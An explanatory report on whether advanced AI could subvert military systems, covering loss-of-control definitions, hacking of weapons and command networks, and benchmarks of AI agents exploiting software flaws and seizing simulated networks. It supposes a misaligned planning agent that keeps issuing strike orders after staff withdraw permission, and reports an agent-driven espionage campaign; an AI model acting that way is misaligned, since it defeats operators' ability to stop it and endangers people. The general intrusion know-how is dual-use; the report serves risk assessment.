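# Whether advanced AI could turn military systems against their operators

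## Military systems, their operators and what loss of control means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that recognises patterns, makes predictions or selects actions for armed forces. It steers drones over the last stretch of their flight, proposes targets, drafts plans and helps to break into computer networks. The operator of such a system is the person, unit or command with lawful authority over it. Operators have always lost equipment to enemy fire, capture and breakdown, but software adds the possibility that a weapon or command network keeps running and works against the side that fields it. Subverting a system, as opposed to disabling it, means making it serve someone or something other than its operator. How far subversion could reach depends first on what armed forces already let software do.

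### Where AI sits in armed forces in late 2026

Small attack drones are the most visible case. A pilot normally flies one by radio, but jamming can cut the link before the drone reaches its target. In 2024 Ukraine's army developed drones that can finish the attack alone, using a technique known as terminal guidance. A camera and an image-recognition model keep the target in view and steer the drone towards it. As of May 2026, press accounts still described humans as in charge of these operations. There are also claims of greater autonomy. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that a Kargu 2 drone had hunted down a human target in Libya the year before. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that ten drones with no link to any human had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier, but this account remains unproven.

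Targeting support happens further from the front. In the Gaza war, Israel used one system, Habsora, to list buildings for attack and another, Lavender, to list about 37,000 people. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System does comparable work for American forces. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that Maven had run a government version of the language model Grok during the war with Iran. The department's chief AI officer said the result was more than 2,000 munitions used against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or one target about every three minutes. At that pace, how long an officer has to consider each target matters as much as whether an officer formally approves it.

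Militaries also use language models for staff work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for research, document work and image analysis. By 2024, a laboratory at China's National Defense University had built an AI commander that plays the commander-in-chief in war simulations. The typical tool in cyber operations is an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign in which an allegedly state-sponsored group had Anthropic's agent Claude Code carry out much of the tactical work, at request rates that no human team could match.

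The near term, the period used here to judge which dangers are plausible, runs from December 2026 to about the end of 2029. Most weapons that armed forces will field by then probably exist already or are on order, but the models inside them can change within months. The latest Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that models anyone can download trail frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, by 3 to 12 months (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). If that gap holds, models as capable as those the leading companies have in late 2028 will be available to most armed forces, and to many other groups, before the period ends. The United States also plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

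### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09, which also sets rules on human judgment over force. Its definition includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. In September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts settled on a similar description.

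Broadly defined, autonomous weapons include ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx, which track and fire on incoming missiles by criteria the crew set beforehand. Navies have had such guns since the 1970s. On some readings, even land mines qualify. France reserves the term for a weapon that can change its own rules of operation, and the British defence ministry for one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Few weapons in service, if any, would meet the French test. Two officials can therefore agree on all the facts about the weapons in use and still disagree about whether any of them are autonomous.

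No treaty settles the matter. States meeting at the UN in November 2026 agreed to further talks on autonomous weapons but left open whether any future measures would bind them, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

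Autonomy is not by itself a loss of control. A ship's crew that switches its gun to automatic no longer decides on each shot, but it has a better chance of protecting the ship, as it intended. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to move the flock without directing each sheep.

### The parts of a military system

A hypothetical drone unit has a dozen soldiers and sixty attack drones, and is based a few kilometres behind a front line. Each drone carries a camera, a satellite navigation receiver, a radio, a small computer for target recognition and an explosive charge. The pilots work from a dugout. Headquarters chooses targets with the help of a planning agent built on a language model, and sends them to the unit over a data network. The planning agent is slightly more advanced than the staff tools described above, but the rest of the equipment is ordinary. The unit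 is part of a larger command and control system, meaning the people, software and communication links through which orders reach forces and reports come back.

| Part | In the drone unit | How it could work against the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, navigation receivers | False signals shift the computed position, so the drone strikes a friendly trench |
| Decision software | Target recognition on the drone, planning agent at headquarters | The software takes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, or proposes targets that suit someone else |
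| Communication links | Radio control, video feed, data network | An intruder watches the video or sends commands that the drone accepts |
| Weapons | Airframe, fuze, explosive charge | The charge explodes while the crew is loading it |
| Supply | Batteries, spare parts, software updates, contractors | One corrupted update reaches all sixty drones |
| People who authorise force | Pilots, unit commander, headquarters staff | A false report leads a commander to order the wrong strike |

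A faulty camera affects one drone, but a faulty planning agent, data network or update server may affect many units. The people in the last row are a less independent check than they appear, because most of what they know about the battlefield comes through the other parts of the system.

### Disabled, misled, commandeered or acting on its own

Suppose one of the drones stops, turns round and flies back towards the dugout. The pilot may be unable to tell why, and which party controls the drone depends on the cause.

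Jamming may have disabled the radio link, so the drone follows a built-in instruction to return. The pilot has lost control of the drone, but nobody else has taken control. The enemy has stopped it from doing its job but cannot steer it.

An enemy can mislead a drone by spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. The drone still follows its pilot's commands, and its software runs as its makers intended, but it can compute the wrong position and head for the wrong place. This gives the enemy partial control, limited by how well the enemy can predict the drone's response.

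Commandeering a military system requires access to it. An enemy who breaks into a drone's control link can send commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's, and so choose what it attacks and when. An insider, such as a technician, a contractor who writes the updates or a staff officer with a valid password, can do the same without breaking in. Such a person has access without authority, which is why "operator" is defined by lawful authority and not by who holds the controls.

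The drone may also be acting on its own, a phrase that covers two different situations. In the first, recognition software mistakes the dugout for an enemy position. The software has no aim of its own, so nobody is in control. In the second, an AI agent at headquarters might pursue something that neither its developers nor its operators intended, which is called misalignment, and might continue after the staff object. It is then reasonable to say that the AI is in control. Chin and colleagues treat an AI system as capable of holding control once it shows enough goal-directed behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. Agents that plan operations or conduct cyberattacks are more likely to meet that standard than the image-recognition model on a small drone.

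One of these conditions can lead to another. When jamming cuts the link to a drone with terminal guidance, the recognition software keeps running without human supervision. An enemy who meant only to disable the drone has then made it impossible to recall.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" is older than the debate about AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, looked at how several industries use it. In US defence documents it can mean that an adversary has gained control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, but it can also refer to stolen information, mishaps in air combat or interference with command and control. Aviation rules use it for cases where a remote pilot can no longer command an unmanned aircraft.

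Writers on AI safety usually use "loss of control" to mean a failure of human control over an AI system. Somani and colleagues (2025), at the research institute RAND, apply it to situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Bengio and colleagues use it more strictly, for cases in which advanced AI systems have come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". They include both cases in which people passively hand over control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

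These usages apply to different events in the drone unit. If an enemy hijacks a drone, the older defence sense applies, but neither AI-safety definition does, because a human adversary is steering and the software on board is narrow. The Singapore Consensus explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. If the planning agent keeps sending strike orders after the staff have withdrawn its permission, RAND's definition applies. The Singapore definition applies only if the staff have no evident way to cut the agent off, so it does not apply if a sergeant can unplug the server.

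Whether loss of control is possible today depends on how it is defined. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI capabilities were still insufficient for it, and added that assessing this risk remains more prediction than empirical science. Their judgement concerns general-purpose models permanently escaping human control, and does not apply to an enemy turning a drone against its operators.

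For military systems, a useful definition of loss of control is a state in which operators can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, whatever the cause. This is close to the wording in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but it also covers weapons and networks.

### Severity and persistence

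This definition covers everything from a stray drone to a war, so it needs a scale. Stix and colleagues propose rating events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Its two components are the difficulty of preventing the AI system from doing more damage and the difficulty of halting the process it has already set off. The second component matters a great deal in war. Staff can switch off a planning agent in seconds, but that would not stop an artillery exchange that its false report had already started.

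On these axes they distinguish three degrees.

- Deviation causes some harm and is easy to contain. A drone leaves its assigned area and hits an empty barn before the pilot brings it down.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. The authors' own military example is an AI system that escalates a conflict and triggers mutual bombing, with devastation that stays confined to a region.
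- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. A military route to it would be a nuclear exchange set off by AI, if the resulting nuclear winter led to a collapse of agriculture from which humanity never recovered.

The scale rests on little evidence about warfare. The Apollo team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four strict, and only one had large-scale war as its outcome. The team drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about 1.4 billion dollars, a figure adapted from a US assessment of national risks. That line suits civilian disasters better than battles. A modern destroyer costs more than 1.4 billion dollars, so a single friendly missile could cause enough damage to cross the line, even if the crew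 that fired it shut down the launcher at once.

Another weakness is that the paper uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, on the grounds that longer events tend to cost more. In military systems, the most severe events are often not the longest. Sixty drones that attack their own battalion do terrible damage and run out of battery within the hour. Malicious code in a supply database may misdirect spare parts for a year without killing anyone.

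Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper, since none of the concrete scenarios fell below their threshold and including it would make the term cover everyday software failures. For armed forces, there is good reason to keep deviation as the lowest degree of loss of control, because the fault that sends one drone astray may be present in a thousand others and, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, some deviations could be early warnings of worse. They worry more about what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access to cause a serious loss of control once something triggers it.

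### What operators need in order to be in control

Severity and persistence describe an event after control has failed. To find where control might fail, Chin and colleagues first define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They derive four requirements from this definition.

Operators must first be able to set goals and change them. The unit's commander does this by choosing a target and calling off the attack when civilians appear. A drone that has flown beyond radio range fails this requirement, however accurately it flies, because no one can give it a new goal. Changing goals can also do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a government's AI border-monitoring system becomes unreliable because of a small, repairable fault. The government sends battle-ready troops to fill the gap, and the neighbouring state reads this as aggression, which may start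 a war.

The second requirement is a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. An autonomous weapon contains the whole loop, so an error at any stage can carry through to the explosion without a human seeing it. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. A drone's target recognition can fail in the same way, mislabelling an object that its sensors have detected.

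Operators also need enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs their plans, a principle that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. An air-defence battery that can shoot down any single missile may be helpless against a thousand at once. In the drone unit, the limit is attention, because a dozen soldiers cannot watch sixty video feeds. The capacity must also be available when it is needed. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only during business hours, so the French and Italians had to respond to an incident that occurred outside them.

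The last requirement is alignment, which means that the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. The paper's example of failure is a delivery driver who steals the truck. The driver has full control of the vehicle and the company has none, just as an army has no control of a drone that an enemy has commandeered. Alignment can also fail without malice. If headquarters scores its planning agent by the number of targets it processes, the agent may come to favour quantity over accuracy. Two friendly units can also work against each other, for instance when one unit's automatic jammer brings down the other's drones.

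There is a trade-off between a military system's capacity and its alignment. A drone that needs its operator's approval at every step stays close to the operator's wishes but is useless when its communications are jammed. Removing that requirement lets the drone attack despite jamming, but it could then attack the wrong target with nobody able to intervene. Much of the dispute over military autonomy is about how to balance capacity and alignment.

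The framework's drawback is its breadth. Under its terms, an army that is simply outgunned has lost control because its capacity falls short, even though nobody has subverted anything. The framework works best for locating a failure, but one must still ask who, if anyone, gained from it.

Control exists at several levels. A battalion can lose one drone, or all sixty, and still hold its part of the front. But if every drone unit in the army installs the same faulty update, they lose their drones at the same time, and the army may have no unaffected reserve. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it is one way a deviation in a single weapon could grow into a bounded loss of control.

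## Hacking weapons and command networks

An enemy who wants every drone unit to install the same faulty update must first break into the computers that distribute it. The intruder usually starts with limited access, gained through one user's password or one unpatched program, and then looks for ways to reach more of the system. How far the intruder gets determines whether they can only steal secrets or can also take control of the system.

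### From a foothold to giving orders

Much of what the public knows about breaking into American weapons comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* describes attackers who take the easiest way in, widen their access and then wait for a good moment to strike. Crews may not realise how many ways into a weapon there are. Even a weapon with no internet connection can take in data through a USB device, a radio receiver or a radar receiver. Many weapons also share networks with logistics and personnel systems, which tend to have weaker protection.

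An intruder who steals a supply clerk's password at the drone unit's headquarters can at first do only what the clerk can do. To see the operators' screens, the intruder needs either an administrator's permissions or an unencrypted link. In one American test, messages inside a weapon system were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Watching is the easiest hostile act to hide because it doesn't alter the system.

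To alter data, an intruder needs permission to write as well as read it, and must understand it well enough to make the false version plausible. If the intruder relabels a friendly trench as an enemy one, the new label has to match the map, the drone video and what the pilots remember. The staff could also notice any change the intruder makes.

Blocking commands indiscriminately is easy. A jammer can do it without access to the target's systems, and in some American tests, merely scanning a weapon's software shut parts of it down. Blocking one chosen order, such as a recall, while everything else appears to work is much harder. The intruder has to control the path the order takes and act within seconds, and the attack fails if operators send the order over another radio.

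Issuing commands is usually the hardest step. The intruder has to know what state the weapon is in and which commands it accepts, and has to make those commands appear to come from the operator. A single false command may be enough to crash a drone, but flying it to a target takes a stream of commands and usually a view through its camera. Many weapons also need a person to load or arm them, and that person may notice something is wrong.

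In a civilian case in 2015, researchers entered a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component, crossed to the car's internal network, and gained the ability to shut off the engine and control the brakes. They had first studied the car's software in detail. Anyone can buy a Jeep to study, but an enemy usually has to capture a missile or steal its designs to study it.

### The 2018 audit

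The auditors reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers found flaws that could defeat the mission of nearly every major weapon that the Pentagon tested during development. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. A third team made a message appear that told users to insert two quarters to continue.

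These teams mostly used simple methods. One guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several found default passwords on the internet. Some flaws were already known. In one case, the programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the new team used the others to take control again.

Operators were also poor at detecting intrusions. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal for it. A third system had software that correctly flagged the intrusion, but its warning light was always red and the crew had learned to ignore it. Operators cannot try to regain control if they do not know they have lost it, and even those who knew did not always succeed. One crew tried to shut the testers out, but the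 testers easily got around the attempt.

One weapon system satisfactorily kept out remote users, but not insiders, such as a dishonest technician, or "near-siders". The Pentagon uses that word for people who have physical access to a system but aren't authorised to use it, such as a visitor touring a warship.

The audit may overstate the danger. The weapons were still in development, so their makers had a chance to fix the flaws before any unit received them. Programme officials also complained that testers had more information and access than a real enemy would. Testers and officials of the National Security Agency replied that this help makes up for the time and money that a capable state could spend. The unclassified report's phrase "full control" is also vague. GAO left out details that could identify a weapon, and none of its examples describes a test team aiming or firing a weapon.

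In other respects the audit probably understates the danger. Most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined state could spend months or years on a single weapon. Testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They did not examine counterfeit parts, and in one case they could not test the contractor's network, on which the weapon relied. Some programmes had not been tested. The audit is therefore good evidence that weapons were easy to break into a decade ago, but much weaker evidence of how well an intruder could direct one in battle.

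### What American testers report now

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether weapons can survive the attacks they are likely to face, including cyberattacks. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, gives survivability results for 12 systems. Six passed, four failed and two passed in part. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason the other six fell short. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) had passed.

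Half is better than 30 per cent, but 12 systems are a small sample. If every system still had a 30 per cent chance of passing, six or more out of 12 would pass in about one year in eight. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and survivability covers physical attack and electronic warfare as well as hacking. American weapons may have become harder to hack, but these results are not enough to show it. DOT&E also rated only 16 of 26 test efforts as fully adequate, and cyber testers were repeatedly barred from some networks and subsystems.

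DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program provides evidence about forces already in the field. It pays for red teams, groups of friendly hackers who imitate a foreign power, to attack the networks of working commands during exercises and at other times. The programme supported more than 70 assessment events in fiscal 2025. DOT&E observed that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access, which is the most encouraging sign in its report. But it also wrote that the teams need more resources, so some of the difficulty may come from that shortage rather than from strong defences.

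In nine missions, teams tested the physical security of military sites. At multiple sites, they found weaknesses that would let an intruder go on to break into the networks. These findings show that the near-sider problem from the 2018 audit, the threat from people nearby, also exists at working bases.

The programme also found that a weakness in one system or command can expose others. Cloud services make it far easier for forces to share data, but they also concentrate the cyber risks of many missions on the same infrastructure. One intrusion can therefore cause several missions to fail at once. Red teams also used access gained in one regional command to prepare attacks in other commands' areas, as a foreign intelligence service might. The exercises provide less evidence of what would happen after an intrusion, because commanders allow only controlled, low-impact effects to avoid disrupting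 the training.

Future reports may contain less evidence. On 27 May 2025 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the test office to cut its staff and drop functions that the law does not require. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Halting a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

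Fiscal 2025 ended only four months after the order, so the cuts had little effect on that year's six passes out of 12. Later figures will be harder to interpret, because if fewer systems fail in 2027, the reason could be better security or fewer people looking for flaws.

### Intercepted, captured and brought down

Evidence of what hackers can do to military systems comes from authorized tests and from enemy attacks in wartime. The public record of the wartime attacks is thin, and both sides have reasons to slant it.

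In 2009 it emerged that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones. The video link was unencrypted, so they could capture it with inexpensive commercial software. US officials found no sign that the militants had interfered with the aircraft. The case shows that an armed drone's operators can unknowingly share their view of the battlefield with the enemy for some time. The militants only received what the drones were broadcasting, so the case is not evidence of a break-in.

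Iran made a far bolder claim in December 2011, after it obtained an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth spy drone. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, an anonymous Iranian engineer said a cyberwarfare team had spoofed the drone's satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* reports that the US military blamed a malfunction, and a senior American official told Fox News that Iran's account was "ludicrous".

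Outside opinion was divided. Several American drone and cyberwarfare experts told the Monitor that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles, and probably many more. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story (Goldsmith 2011, in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*). By contrast, *Iran*, from the trade site AVweb, gives the impression that experts found it plausible. It also notes that the method would have spared Iran from having to break the drone's encrypted control link.

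Even if the Iranian engineer's account is entirely true, Iran gave the drone a false position and never gave it an order. The drone was also unarmed. The case does prove that an advanced drone can end up in enemy hands, where engineers can study it. The engineer said that his colleagues had learned their technique from drones they had captured earlier.

Ukraine offers a clearer example of false commands. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed an officer of the 112th Separate Territorial Defense Brigade whose unit defends Kyiv against Russian drones. Some of these drones turn back when they lose their signal, so the unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. It has also sent commands while posing as the drone's operator. For a time, it used a command to reconnect, which made the drone drop its real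 controller, find no other and fall to the ground.

According to the officer, the unit reached the last and hardest step against weapons in use. But it could send only one command, which had one effect, and the method worked only for a time. In this report's terms, the unit disabled the drone by briefly impersonating its operator. Nobody flew the drone back to the Russians who had launched it. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the reporters that any advantage of this kind is temporary.

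Both sides are also removing the link that such tricks exploit. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam, and they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia has made some of its Shahed attack drones autonomous. Electronic defences over Kyiv stop the Shaheds that rely on satellite navigation or radio, but autonomous ones still get through, the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov explains in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. A drone that takes no outside commands is hard to hijack in flight, so an enemy has to reach its software before launch or deceive its sensors.

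### The US Army's new command network

A command network is a more valuable target than a drone. The US Army is building one called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, and Palantir, a data analysis company, lead the work. Howitzer crews used NGC2 to fire 26 missions in a live-fire exercise in 2025, so false data in such a network could affect where shells land.

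BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) quotes an internal memo of 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access.

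These flaws would have made an intruder's first steps much easier. Anyone with the supply clerk's password could have reached the whole network, and with no log, investigators would have struggled to work out what an intruder had seen or done.

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said that the service had worked with the developer to rank and mitigate the flaws (Collins, 2025). That is a reasonable defence, since armies inspect prototypes to find such problems. No one has reported that an enemy exploited the flaws described in the memo.

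In June 2026, the Army announced that NGC2 was moving from prototype to delivery (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August the network combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that they now review every application before it enters service and scan the software continuously. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. These measures directly address several of Chiulli's complaints, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the Army.

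The problem predates NGC2. According to Fortune (2016), Pentagon testers warned in 2015 that WIN-T, an earlier Army battlefield network, still had cyber weaknesses that endangered the wider defence network because so many systems were interconnected. The Army wanted both networks because they connect its systems, which also makes them attractive to intruders.

### Firing a hacked weapon at its owner

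None of these cases involves an intruder taking over an armed system and firing it at the force that owned it. No government appears to have publicly confirmed such an event.

Secrecy may explain part of this. An army that had suffered such an attack would have good reason to hide it, and might not recognise it. The crew in the 2018 audit who mistook an attack for an ordinary crash could as easily have mistaken a hacked strike for friendly fire. A state with deep access to an enemy's missiles would also probably save that access for a major war, since using it once could reveal it.

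The war in Ukraine counts against the idea that hijacking weapons is easy. Both armies fly large numbers of drones, and each would gain from turning the other's drones against it and publicising the fact, yet few such cases have been reported. A simpler explanation than secrecy is that hijacking a drone is seldom worth the effort. A defender who can make a drone crash has already removed the threat. To send it back against its operators, the defender would have to find their position and steer the drone there before the battery ran out, and the attack would produce only one small explosion.

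An intruder in a command network who altered target coordinates in shared data could misdirect many guns at once without sending a command to any of them. The army's own crews would fire, believing that the order was sound. No such attack is publicly known, and crews could defeat one by checking targets against a second source. But testers have repeatedly managed the early steps of getting in, staying unnoticed and changing data. The remaining obstacle is mostly the skilled labour of studying an unfamiliar military system for months and making each false entry convincing. AI agents that can do part of that work would let attackers attempt this with fewer skilled people.

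## What AI adds to hacking, and cyber weapons that run themselves

Much of the skilled work in hacking goes into exploitation, which means turning a flaw in a program into a working attack. A flaw by itself may only crash the program. To gain control of the computer, an attacker must work out how the program arranges its memory, get past several layers of protection and chain many small steps together. Even specialists have long found this difficult. During 2026, frontier models became able to do a growing share of this work.

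### From a flaw to a working attack

In *ExploitGym* (2026), Wang, Schiller and colleagues measured this ability on 898 real flaws in widely used software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Academics designed the test, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped run parts of it.

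For each flaw, an AI agent received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It then had two hours to read a secret that it could reach only by running code with privileges it was not supposed to have. A second AI agent checked whether the first had used the assigned flaw. The companies' usual safety filters were turned off to find the limit of what the models could do.

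| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Still working with standard protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |

The totals come from tests with standard protections switched off. One protection moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places in memory each time the program starts. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections on and repeated the successful attacks, most failed. Four other models had exploited 15 flaws or fewer, and none of their attacks worked with the protections on.

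The totals are too low in other ways. Claude Mythos Preview reached the secret 226 times, but in 69 cases it used a different flaw from the assigned one. The scoring excluded those cases, although a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. When the team extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

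Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site, reports that the model scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. Claude Mythos Preview scored 17.5 per cent in May, with 157 successes. If OpenAI kept the same time limit and settings, the best score more than doubled in four months. The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on another test, ExploitBench, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Models' training data may include information about older flaws, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how a model would perform against a weapon whose flaws nobody has published.

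### A whole network without human help

Exploiting one flaw rarely gives an attacker a whole network. To test whether models could carry out the remaining steps, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers did not deliberately include a way in. Both models in the title still broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best result had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

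Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents in this test started with a network connection but no password, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These runs cost 168 and 429 dollars respectively, so an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

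The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had to turn off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But military systems can also lack alert defenders. The test team that went unnoticed for weeks in the 2018 weapons audit would have had time for dozens of 15-hour runs.

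### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Outside the laboratory, attackers have so far used AI for more ordinary work. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers took software that security testers use to direct AI agents and combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They exploited only known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

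The agency had published its annual report three weeks earlier. Software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements could be true if most attackers are using AI to exploit old weaknesses that their victims never repaired. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reports that sceptics noted in June that the release of a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview had brought no cyber catastrophe.

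Limited access explains part of the gap between test scores and real attacks. Companies' safeguards on their best models obstruct casual misuse. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit under the default instructions. Attackers who want to avoid filters use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

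If that gap holds, a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability will be available for download between January and April 2027. AISI did not predict this, because it had not yet seen an open model match the large jumps of April 2026. Even with a two-year gap, such a model would arrive in the near term, and a state with its own AI laboratories does not need to wait for a public release.

### How far this carries over to weapons

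Of all military systems, headquarters networks are the most like the networks in these tests. They use commercial operating systems, office software and cloud services, and the US Army's new command network runs applications from dozens of outside companies. An agent that can take over a company's Windows network has most of the skills it would need to take over a headquarters network. Once inside, it could also read the staff's messages and maps to learn how to make false entries plausible.

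AI is further from being able to hack missiles, aircraft and air-defence guns. An agent in ExploitGym had the program's source code and a description of the flaw, but an enemy attacking a missile usually has neither. The missile's software may run on processors made for that weapon, and any model's training data will contain little about it. AI could greatly speed up the study of a captured or stolen copy, but an attacker would first have to obtain one.

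Results on other unfamiliar equipment are mixed. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, describes how the company tests models on real software and hardware, without planted flaws or hints about where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, Elite.

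Industrial control systems, the special-purpose computers that run pumps and turbines, are more like weapons than office servers are, because their software moves physical machinery. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated attack on one. In May 2026 Claude Mythos became the first frontier model to complete it, according to *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a trade brief from Tech Jacks Solutions. The attack has only seven steps, and AISI built the target system for the test. No public test appears to have used a frontier model to attack a weapon in service.

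A frontier model runs in a data centre and controls its tools over a connection, so it cannot reach a weapon on a separated network, which has no outside connection. A person or an infected device has to carry the malicious code across, and the code then has to work without the model's help. The agents' main advantage in the tests was that they could try something, watch it fail and try again, and that advantage is lost here. ExploitGym even let them reset the target after a crash. If a real launcher crashes, its crew may start to ask why, although the crews in the 2018 audit often did not.

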